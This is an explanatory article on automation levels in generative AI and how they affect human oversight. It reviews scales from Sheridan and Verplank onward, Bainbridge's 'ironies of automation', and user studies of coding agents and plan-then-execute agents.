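# Adjustable automation levels in generative AI: effects on users and on human oversight

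## What an automation level is and how it can change

Automation means that a machine does something a person used to do. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, adds that the machine does it independently. An automation level is how much of a task a system does without the user, from offering suggestions to acting alone. A word processor works at a low level when it underlines a misspelt word and at a higher level when it corrects the word as the user types.

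Generative AI systems produce text, code, images and other content on request. A system that carries out several steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, file system or command line, is called an agent. The same system can often do a job at several levels of automation. For example, it might suggest a sentence, draft a whole letter, ask before sending it, or send it without asking. As the level rises, the person goes from writing the letter to editing it, then to approving it, then to finding out later what was sent. At the higher levels, the person's role is mostly human oversight, which means monitoring the system with the power to correct, override or stop it.

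Researchers working on cockpits, power stations and remote-controlled machines have studied automation levels since at least the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### The ten-step scale

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching their limits in deep water, computers were getting smaller and cheaper, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. So engineers needed a way to talk about machines that did part of the work. In paraphrase, the steps are:

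1. The human does everything.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer picks an action, and the human decides whether to carry it out.
5. The computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer picks an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.
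8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and also determines whether the human should hear about it.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The biggest change for the user comes between steps 5 and 6. If the user is out of the room, the action goes ahead at step 6 but not at step 5. Many AI agents work at step 5 for at least some of their actions, using an approval prompt, which is a message that asks the user to allow or refuse a particular action before the agent takes it.

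Even in 1978, the automation level could change. In one system from the same laboratory, an operator could record a routine for a mechanical arm, such as taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, then run it with one button and take back control by pulling on the control stick.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number describes many real systems poorly. For example, a hospital system might automate most of the monitoring of a patient's vital signs and most of the diagnosis but leave treatment entirely to the doctor, so no single level on the scale fits it.

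In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The hospital system then has a high level for the first two functions and a level of zero for the others. In a different hospital, a doctor might make the diagnosis and an automatic pump deliver the drug. They wanted designers to have an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

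The split also makes a common design mistake easier to see. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that tools meant to support a decision often end up automating it. A typical AI decision aid gives a recommendation and then an explanation. The system has done the analysis and made the choice before the person starts thinking, so the person has to work backwards from its answer. A popular remedy is to require people to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Holmberg and colleagues think this only partly solves the problem, because the person and the system still do their analyses separately, and the person must still make sense of the system's analysis afterwards.

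The paper describes two kinds of tool that do less. One lays out evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any of them. The other provides no analysis and prompts people with questions about their own reasoning. The paper is short and conceptual, with no experiment, so it shows where engagement could drop but doesn't measure by how much.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper's running example is an agent that prepares a research report, but the same differences between levels appear when an agent books a trip. Suppose a traveller wants five days in Lisbon in May for under £900.

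| User's role | What happens | What the traveller can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | She plans the trip and makes the bookings. The agent offers search terms and summarises hotel reviews when she clicks a button. | Everything. The agent takes no action until she calls on it. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She hands over the flight search and keeps the choice of hotel. Both add to a shared itinerary. | Change the agent's work directly, or take any part of it back. |
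| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and searches on its own, and returns with questions. Is a stopover acceptable? Which part of the city does she like? | Answer, comment, pause the agent, ask for changes. She may have no way to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent chooses the flights and the hotel. It stops when it needs her airline password, and for a yes or no before it pays. | Say beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them. |
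| 5. Observer | The agent books the whole trip. If the hotel is full, it picks another. | Read the log, or switch the agent off. |

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike to the traveller because the agent interrupts her at both, but they differ in what she has to contribute. At level 3 she is a consultant, and to answer a question like "what matters to you in a hotel?" she has to supply something the agent lacks. At level 4 she is an approver, and she can say yes to a hotel the agent has already chosen without having thought about hotels at all. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this as an open problem at level 4, since disengaged users take less care and approve things they did not mean to. They add that an agent may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. It could, for example, ask before buying a non-refundable fare but not before booking a two-hour connection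 in an unfamiliar airport, which might ruin the trip.

They mainly argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended if the job is simple enough. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act on an intention. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

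This seems right about design, but it is harder to maintain when measuring an agent's level. The proposed test is to run the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it passes. An agent could fail the first round because its designers made it wait for permission, or because it is not good enough to finish alone. Both cases would get the same level unless someone read the logs to see why the agent needed help.

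More autonomy is not automatically better in this framework. Low levels suit people who are trying to learn the task, and work where mistakes are expensive. High levels suit work with many small, low-stakes choices. Level 5 is the hardest to justify, since errors compound over many steps with no one to catch them, though Feng and his co-authors allow for cases where a user's interference would make the result worse. (They also propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may run.)

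### Who changes the level

Automation is called adaptable when the user changes its level, and adaptive when the system changes it based on the user, the task or the situation. Johnson (2025) lists the operator's state, the operator's performance and the wider context as typical triggers for adaptive changes. The traveller is using adaptable automation when they get tired of approval prompts and tell the agent to book any train under £40 without asking. If prices then jump and the agent starts asking again in response, that change is adaptive.

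Users who control the automation level may not know which one serves them best, or may never change the setting. A system that switches levels for them can choose the wrong one, and they may not notice the switch.

Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) tested adaptive automation in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*. Fifty people played a computer game in which a person and a robot sort deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels, so neither could finish alone. The robot could offer all the possible actions and let the person choose, propose its preferred action and wait for a yes, or switch to that action and report it. These options correspond closely to steps 2, 5 and 7 of the ten-step scale. Teams did best when the robot adjusted its autonomy to the situation instead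 of staying at a fixed level, and players also rated the adjusting robot as the most intelligent.

After a pilot study, the researchers wrote the switching rules by hand for this game, which had only a few situations to plan for. A general assistant would face many more. The experiment also compared adaptive automation only with fixed levels, so it provides little evidence about whether the players would have done as well if they had controlled the switching themselves.

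Salikutluk and colleagues cite a study of a system that helped people switch between electricity tariffs and let them adjust its autonomy. Half the participants moved up to a semi-autonomous setting, the rest stayed at the lowest one, and nobody chose full autonomy. They also cite interviews about responding to cyberattacks, where people wanted the AI to have more autonomy when the risk was low and wanted more control themselves when the stakes were high. That preference is sensible, but it assumes that people can tell beforehand how risky a situation is.

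### What happens to the person

Researchers have names for several things that go wrong when people work with automation. The names overlap, and researchers do not always use them the same way.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It can lead to two kinds of error. The traveller might approve a flight that lands a day late because the agent proposed it, or she might fail to notice that her passport has expired because the agent never mentioned it. Complacency is a related problem, in which a person watches a system less and less because it has been reliable. Overreliance is broader and covers any use of automation where doing or checking the work oneself would give a better result. The goal is calibrated trust, which means trusting a system's output when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong.

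Loss of situation awareness is a different problem, because it can affect even people who are quite suspicious of the machine. Someone who is "out of the loop" has not been making the decisions, and so does not know the current situation. A traveller who planned her own trip would know that the Tuesday train is the last one that makes the connection, but if an agent planned it for her, she might only find out on the platform.

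*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how all this fits together. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But operators are still left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. The irony is that the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on the operators, and automation has made them worse at what they still have to do.

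One reason she gives is that manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a rusty one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also need a mental picture of the current state, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than normal because something unusual is happening.

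Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge notes that making operators keep a written log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises when the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator. Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check its decisions as they come. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis.

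Bainbridge's remedies require spending or reduce performance. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators. Where people have to check the details of the computer's decisions, it would need to use methods and a speed they can follow, even if better methods exist. The most successful systems, which almost never need a human, may need the most spending on training. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This was an unplanned form of adaptable automation. She took it as a sign of how much operators value their skill, and of how bad it is to have a job that is both boring and responsible.

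*Ironies of Automation* is an argument of a few pages, based on other people's studies and on knowledge of the industry. Estimates of the size of the effects have to come from other sources.

### The 2014 meta-analysis and the argument over it

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments, all from before generative AI, that compared at least two degrees of automation. "Degree" here combines the two ideas above. A system has more automation if it works at a higher level within a function, takes on later functions such as choosing and acting, or does both. Their hypothesis was nicknamed "the lumberjack effect", because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, restate it as the claim that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation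 works, but makes things worse when it fails.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means the measure rises with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
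| Performance when the automation breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The firmest result is that more automation helped with routine work. Recovery from failure got worse on average. Five of the nine experiments showed worse recovery, and three showed essentially no effect. The workload result is weak. More automation felt easier in six experiments, no different in four, and harder in two.

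The most cited finding comes from the six experiments that crossed from automating analysis to automating choice. When the team looked only at these, the correlation with recovery went from −0.34 to −0.90. This suggests that a system that tells people what is going on is much safer to lose than one that tells them what to do. But the size of the correlation should carry little weight, because only two of the six experiments had measured recovery and the team ran this comparison after seeing the data. The direction fits Bainbridge's account, since people who still choose their own actions keep up the skill and the mental picture. The team also found no middle level that gave the benefits without the costs.

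Critics pointed out that most of the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested licensed nuclear operating crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

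Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated assistant kept working, so more help from it would not be expected to do harm. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. Each ordering of the conditions had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did rise with automation. The first objection seems decisive insofar as the claim is about automation failing, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and his co-authors concede that the question remains open for complex real work.

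### What generative AI changes

Generative AI is even further from the conditions in which this evidence was gathered. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) describes it as automating all four functions at once, for people with no training, in any subject. The classic effects were found in trained operators doing bounded tasks, and it is unknown whether they persist, grow or change form under the new conditions. The difference in training is perhaps a little overstated, since many of those operators were students who had practised a simulation for an experiment. The difference between bounded and unbounded tasks seems more important.

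An industrial plant has target values, so an operator can see when a temperature is outside its range, and an engineer can set an alarm for it. An itinerary, a legal summary or a piece of software has no such range. Several quite different versions might be fine, and a bad one can read as well as a good one. To check one, the user has to judge its quality, which may take much of the knowledge and effort they hoped to save.

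The user also states the goal in ordinary language, which leaves things out. A traveller who asks for "somewhere cheap near the centre" hasn't specified a price, a distance, or whether a shared bathroom is all right. At a low level of automation she settles these points as she goes along, but at a high level the agent settles them, and she might never find out that there was a choice. So an agent can carry out every step correctly and still book a trip she doesn't want. This kind of failure is rare when the task is to hold a pressure steady.

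A single assistant can now cover most of the scale. In one conversation, it can explain how rail passes work, compare three of them, recommend one and buy it. Some products let users set the level explicitly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings that determine which actions need approval. Often the wording of the request sets the level. A traveller who writes "get me to Lisbon" instead of "What are my options for getting to Lisbon?" hands the choice to the assistant, which crosses the line between analysis and choice that worried Onnasch and her colleagues. In the plants that Bainbridge wrote about, engineers fixed the level in advance, and the employer could at least schedule simulator practice. The user of a general-purpose assistant may change the level several times in an afternoon, usually with no training in how each change affects their attention.

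## Programmers with a code assistant and with a coding agent

Programmers were among the first to have generative AI at several automation levels for the same job. A code assistant suggests code as they type and answers questions in a chat panel. A coding agent takes a description of a task, edits the files, runs the program, and tries again if something fails. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had the same people work with one of each.

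The assistant was GitHub Copilot. The agent was OpenHands, an open-source system with its own command line, browser and file editor.

| Part of the job | With Copilot | With OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the relevant files | Mostly the user | The agent |
| Writing the code | Copilot suggests it, and the user accepts, edits or copies it | The agent writes it into the files |
| Installing what the program needs to run | The user | The agent |
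| Running the program and fixing errors | The user runs it and pastes errors into the chat | The agent runs it and revises the code |
| Deciding whether the result is good enough | The user | The user |

Copilot is at about step 3 on the ten-step scale. OpenHands is at step 7 for each request, because it does the job and then reports what it did.

Chen and her co-authors recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three-quarters reported three or more years of professional programming. In the within-subject experiment, run in April and May 2025, every participant used each tool for 40 minutes, in random order.

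Each person got two tasks of the same type, one per tool. Some added a feature to a popular charting library, such as a switch to dark mode. Some fixed a bug, such as a file reader crashing when commands were in lower case. Others gathered and analysed web data, such as records of at least 50 house sales in Pearl City, Hawaii. In an earlier evaluation, OpenHands had failed the bug and data problems when working alone, so they left room for the user to contribute.

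### More correct solutions, less effort

Participants solved 25% of the problems correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. The success rate more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points, which the paper mistakenly calls a 35% increase. In a sample of 20, these rates amount to about five people with Copilot and twelve with OpenHands. The difference was significant (p = 0.02) in a linear model that accounted for which problem each person had. Nobody solved either of the data problems with Copilot in the time allowed.

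The paper also reports that the agent halved the user's effort, from an average of 25.1 minutes to 12.5 (p = 0.01). This result is less reliable because the researchers measured effort differently for the two tools. For Copilot they counted the total time. For OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent stopping and restarting after the user's next message, so watching the agent work counted as no effort. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes, so the tasks didn't get done any sooner. Users save time only if they can do something else while the agent works, and one participant wrote "im just kind of sitting there". Both effort averages also exclude everyone who failed, so they compare a handful of successful Copilot users with a larger group of successful OpenHands users.

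Afterwards, participants compared the tools on a five-point scale, where 5 favours OpenHands and 1 favours Copilot. The p-values in the table below come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of whether the ratings differ from the neutral 3.

| Comparison | Result | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being able to do new kinds of task | OpenHands better (mean 4.25) | 0.0013 |
| Cognitive load, or how much mental effort the work took | OpenHands lower (mean 3.95) | 0.0006 |
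| Speed | No clear difference | 0.09 |
| Satisfaction | No clear difference | 0.26 |
| Staying in the flow of work | No clear difference | 0.39 |
| Understanding the tool's output | Leaned towards Copilot (mean 2.45) | 0.07 |

Although 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better, this result misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It also reflects only how well participants felt they understood the output, because nobody tested them. Participants rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer but still leaned towards Copilot for future work (p = 0.04). They already knew Copilot well, which might partly explain both results in its favour.

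### From writing to instructing and checking

Participants wrote little of the first version by hand with either tool. They usually pasted the task description into the chat, even with Copilot, where they could have typed and used autocomplete. Most of the change came after the first version.

Copilot users had to install the right version of Python and the right packages, which took one of them about eight minutes. They then ran the program themselves and reported the errors in the chat. OpenHands users told the agent to run the code, asked what it had changed and in which folder, and complained when the result was wrong. One asked whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. Another had not expected it to create ten new files of more than a thousand lines each.

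One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. This fits Bainbridge's account of plant operators, who kept an up-to-date picture of the process by running it. A programmer who fixes a broken installation learns something about how the parts fit together, even if they would rather have skipped the repair.

### How much of this is the automation level?

OpenHands differed from Copilot in more than its automation level. It ran in an unfamiliar web application, while Copilot was in the participants' usual editor. It always used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now several generations old, while Copilot users could choose from several models, including that one. OpenHands also had a browser, and the data problems required collecting information from the web. In the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a browser gives an agent more agency, which is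 separate from autonomy, since OpenHands would still have had the browser if it had asked permission before every step.

By then, Copilot's chat panel also had an agent mode that could edit several files and propose commands for the user to accept. The published instructions did not rule it out, so some participants may have used it, which would make the two conditions more alike. Three of the four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

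*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it compares two modes of the same product, Copilot's Ask mode and Agent mode, with 24 developers working on tasks in an existing codebase. Agent mode cut average completion time by 61.7% and workload, measured by a standard questionnaire, by 57.4%, but did not significantly improve correctness. Developers also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. The saving in effort therefore does not depend on switching products. The gain in correctness is less certain, though a sample of 24 could easily miss a moderate one, and it probably depends on whether the task needs something the assistant cannot do.

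### Do people understand the code?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. Valerie Chen, the first author of the OpenHands paper, is also a co-author of this one. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used only an agent that edited their files. The other half used only a chatbot that could not see their code and gave generic snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1 in the same editor.

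The students then answered up to twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from short extracts. They had to recognise which functions it contained, say what a piece of it was for, and predict the effect of changing it. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, using only the chatbot for help.

Agent users did the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but scored much lower on the questions (Cohen's d above 0.8, conventionally a large effect). When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot group, even though they started from better code. Adjusted for the quality of that code, their results were worse than the chatbot group's.

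I would not read this as a full loss of understanding.

Agent users scored lower than chatbot users on three of the four question types. The exception was predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably the closest to what a programmer needs, since a forgotten function name is easy to look up. The chatbot was much more restricted than Copilot, so the gap between an agent and an ordinary assistant is probably smaller than the one measured.

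How students used the agent also seemed to matter. About four-fifths of their prompts copied the task criteria more or less directly. The seven students who at some point approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for the six who sometimes accepted changes by sending the next prompt. Both groups are tiny, and the students who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming. Even so, these reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, which suggests that reading the agent's changes does not fully replace writing the code.

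Students knew they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway because it was quick and easy. Most liked the idea of being able to switch between the two tools, which would be adaptable automation.

GPT-4.1 is about as old as the models in the OpenHands experiment, so this result may not apply to newer agents. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) provides more recent but weaker evidence from a survey of 33 students whose agents wrote both the specification and the code. Seventeen students felt responsible for defects in the specification, and six of them could not modify the code without the agent. Students who had read more of the agent's code felt more ownership of it. The survey had no comparison group with a less autonomous tool, and all the data were self-reported.

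The loss of understanding therefore probably persists, but its size with current agents is unknown. Better agents could increase it because they need fewer corrections, which gives users fewer reasons to look at the code. They could also reduce it, because they might write shorter programs, and agent users with shorter programs in the tic-tac-toe experiment understood them better.

### Output in everyday work

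Field studies have much larger samples and newer tools, but they measure output more easily than understanding. They often count output in commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared project) and releases (versions packaged for people to use).

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting software projects. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, partly to avoid a comparison group with many undetected AI users. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But even with all three, releases rose by only about 30%.

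Their explanation is that people still have to review and assemble what the AI produces. In their model, the useful output of an agent at any stage is min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is what the agent produces, *h* is the human effort spent on review, and *φ* is how much output a unit of that effort can cover. Anything the agent produces beyond *φh* is useless until someone reviews it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human work. At this elasticity of substitution, if a 1% increase in code at first raised the next stage's output by 0.5%, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only about 26% without more human effort.

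*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates what an agent adds for programmers who already have a code assistant. It studied engineers at Microsoft, who had used Copilot in their editors for years before they got Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than expected from the trend among non-adopters (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the increase did not clearly fade over four months. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the researchers work for a company that sells one of them.

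They also found that engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot's agent, but only 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, an agent at roughly the same automation level. The product, or who uses it and for what, can apparently matter as much as the automation level.

Results from open-source projects look less promising. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* that commits rose by 36% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, but by a non-significant 3% in projects that already used an AI code editor. The standard error on the 3% is consistent with anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%, so this finding conflicts less with the Microsoft result than it seems to. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%, and complex code takes longer to review.

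The size of the gain also depends on how researchers measure it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that perceived gains were more positive than objectively measured ones. Measuring time has also become harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an experiment in which early-2025 AI tools had slowed experienced developers by 19%. In the new data, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

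## Letting users into the planning and the execution of a task

OpenHands worked through each request by itself, so a programmer's main chance to catch a mistake came at the end. Some agents let users step in earlier, either by editing a written plan before work starts or by approving each action before the agent takes it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much users help at these two points.

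The 248 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person used only one of four versions of the same agent, in which planning and execution were each either automatic or open to the user. In the fully automatic version, people saw the plan and the results but could change neither, which is roughly step 7 on the ten-step scale. When execution was open to the user, the agent needed approval for every action, as at step 5.

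### The tasks and the controls

Everyone had the same six tasks and started from the same plans, which GPT-3.5-turbo had written.

| Task | Request | The agent's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Currency | Buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros | Flawed: it puts both trades in one step |
| 2. Credit card | Check the debt on a card, pay off $12,000 from savings, and look up the bills due within 30 days | Flawed: it has no step for finding the full card number |
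| 3. TV repair | Book a repair for 6 pm tomorrow and report the reservation number | Flawed: it has a needless last step, at which the agent booked again |
| 4. Alarm | Set a 7:30 alarm for weekday mornings, but move Thursday's to 8 in the evening | Good |
| 5. Flights | Book London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, and back tomorrow night | Good |
| 6. Japan trip | Plan a week with seven named sights, one of them on a fixed date, and hotels under 10,000 yen a night | Good |

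People in a pilot study had rated the first three tasks as riskier than the others. These were also the three tasks with flawed plans, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of a flawed plan.

Each plan was a numbered outline, and the agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action. Users who could edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete, or split steps. Users who took part in execution saw each action before it ran, such as creating an alarm with a given time and set of days. They could let it proceed, give feedback and have the agent try again, or specify the action by hand from a list. After seeing the result, they could ask for another attempt. They could not go back and change the plan.

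Most people used these controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during execution, 114 did. During execution, they specified an action by hand 445 times and gave feedback 254 times.

### More work, and about the same results

He and his co-authors graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it covers the whole request with all the necessary details. They counted an execution as accurate if the final result was correct, even if the agent had taken harmless extra actions such as a second flight search. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. Calibrated trust then has two formulas, in which **1**[…] equals 1 if everything in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

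- Trust in the plan: *CT*ₚ = **1**[trusts it, grade = 5] + **1**[distrusts it, grade < 5]
- Trust in the execution: *CT*ₑ = **1**[trusts it, result correct] + **1**[distrusts it, result wrong]

| Average | Fully automatic | User in execution | User in planning | User in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution accuracy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
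| Calibrated trust in the plan | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

(The last row leaves out cases where a user's edits had made the plan worse.)

The differences in average execution accuracy are not statistically significant. The fall in plan quality is small but statistically significant, so users who edited plans made them slightly worse overall. He and colleagues had predicted that involving users at each stage would improve calibrated trust and performance, but the results supported none of their four hypotheses.

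Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, while taking part in execution affected effort and people's ratings of their own performance. The study was planned to take thirty minutes, but those who did both needed so much longer that the researchers paid them for an extra ten. People were also less confident about the stages they had worked on. This did not make their trust better calibrated, although lower confidence could have been appropriate because many of the plans and results were wrong.

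A person who trusted every plan would score 0.50 for trust in the plan, because three of the six plans were good. Participants came close to doing so in the fully automatic version, where an average of 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones. He and colleagues attribute this to plausibility, as all the plans were clearly organised and seemed to cover most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

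The formula is a little unfair to users, though. In the credit card task, 79% of people in the fully automatic version trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and 78% of the outcomes were correct. But all of that trust counted as miscalibrated because the plan had a grade below 5. In the Japan task, 81% trusted a plan with a perfect grade, and their trust counted as calibrated even though the outcome was correct only 6% of the time. So *CT*ₚ measures whether people agreed with the graders about the plan, not whether they predicted what the agent would do with it.

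Seeing results made people more suspicious. Every fully automatic run of the currency task failed because the agent made only one of the two trades. The share of people who trusted the agent's work fell from 89% for the plan to 52% for the execution, which means about half the group still accepted a job with a trade missing.

### Repairs, damage and a wrong itinerary

The averages conceal some large differences between tasks.

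| Execution accuracy | Fully automatic | User in execution | User in planning | User in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Currency | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Credit card | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3. TV repair | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Alarm | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Flights | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 6. Japan trip | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

In the currency task, users could fix the plan by splitting the overloaded step in two. Some did, and accuracy rose from zero to 0.13 when users were involved in both planning and execution, though about seven in eight still failed. Users who joined only at the execution stage never succeeded, because they could no longer add the missing step.

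The alarm plan was correct, but users made it worse. When people took part only in planning, the plan's average grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.75, probably because people deleted details the agent needed. They used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 times for adding a step and 126 for splitting one. A line that restates the time of an alarm looks redundant to a person, but it may have been the agent's only source for that time.

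People who were also involved in execution did better on this task, scoring 0.82. On five of the six tasks, they scored higher than those who only edited plans. Taking part in execution may have let some of them correct mistakes they had made earlier.

The Japan trip went wrong during execution. The plan was to show the user several itineraries and ask for a choice, but when execution was automatic, the agent usually picked one that did not fit the request and booked hotels to match. Users who checked each action could correct this, but accuracy rose only from 0.06 to 0.23.

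A user who approves a good plan can't assume that the job will go well. In the experiment, 717 cases had a plan with the top grade, but about a third of them ended in a wrong result. In almost all of those failures, the agent had either filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution has more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Taking part in execution significantly improved accuracy only on the Japan task, and people who took part only in execution did no better on average than people who took part in neither stage. The evidence that editing can harm a good plan is stronger, since plan grades fell significantly on all three tasks that started with a good one.

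### When involvement pays

Whether to involve the user depends partly on how often the agent's plans are flawed. Call that share *q*. Suppose involvement raises accuracy by *g* when the plan is flawed and lowers it by *l* when the plan is good. Then involvement pays when

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*, which is the same as *q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Accuracy on the currency task rose from 0.00 with full automation to 0.13 with full user involvement, so *g* is 0.13. Accuracy on the alarm task fell from 0.95 to 0.82, so *l* is also 0.13. The break-even *q* is therefore one half. If 40 of every 100 plans were flawed, full involvement would rescue about 5 jobs and ruin about 8. If 60 were flawed, it would rescue about 8 and ruin about 5.

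This is only an illustration, and the break-even *q* depends heavily on which tasks are included. Users gained nothing on the credit card task, so the average gain over all three flawed plans is 0.06 rather than 0.13. With that gain and the average loss on the alarm and flight tasks, the break-even *q* is 0.64. If the Japan trip also counts as a task with a good plan, its large gain during execution nearly cancels the losses on the other two, and the break-even *q* drops to 0.22.

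The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed currency trade is ten times as bad as a wrong alarm, the break-even *q* falls from one half to one in eleven. Counting the user's time raises it, because users spend time on good plans as well as bad ones. Better agents should produce fewer flawed plans, which weakens the case for having users edit every plan, unless the agents also get better at questioning harmful edits.

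### How far the experiment generalises

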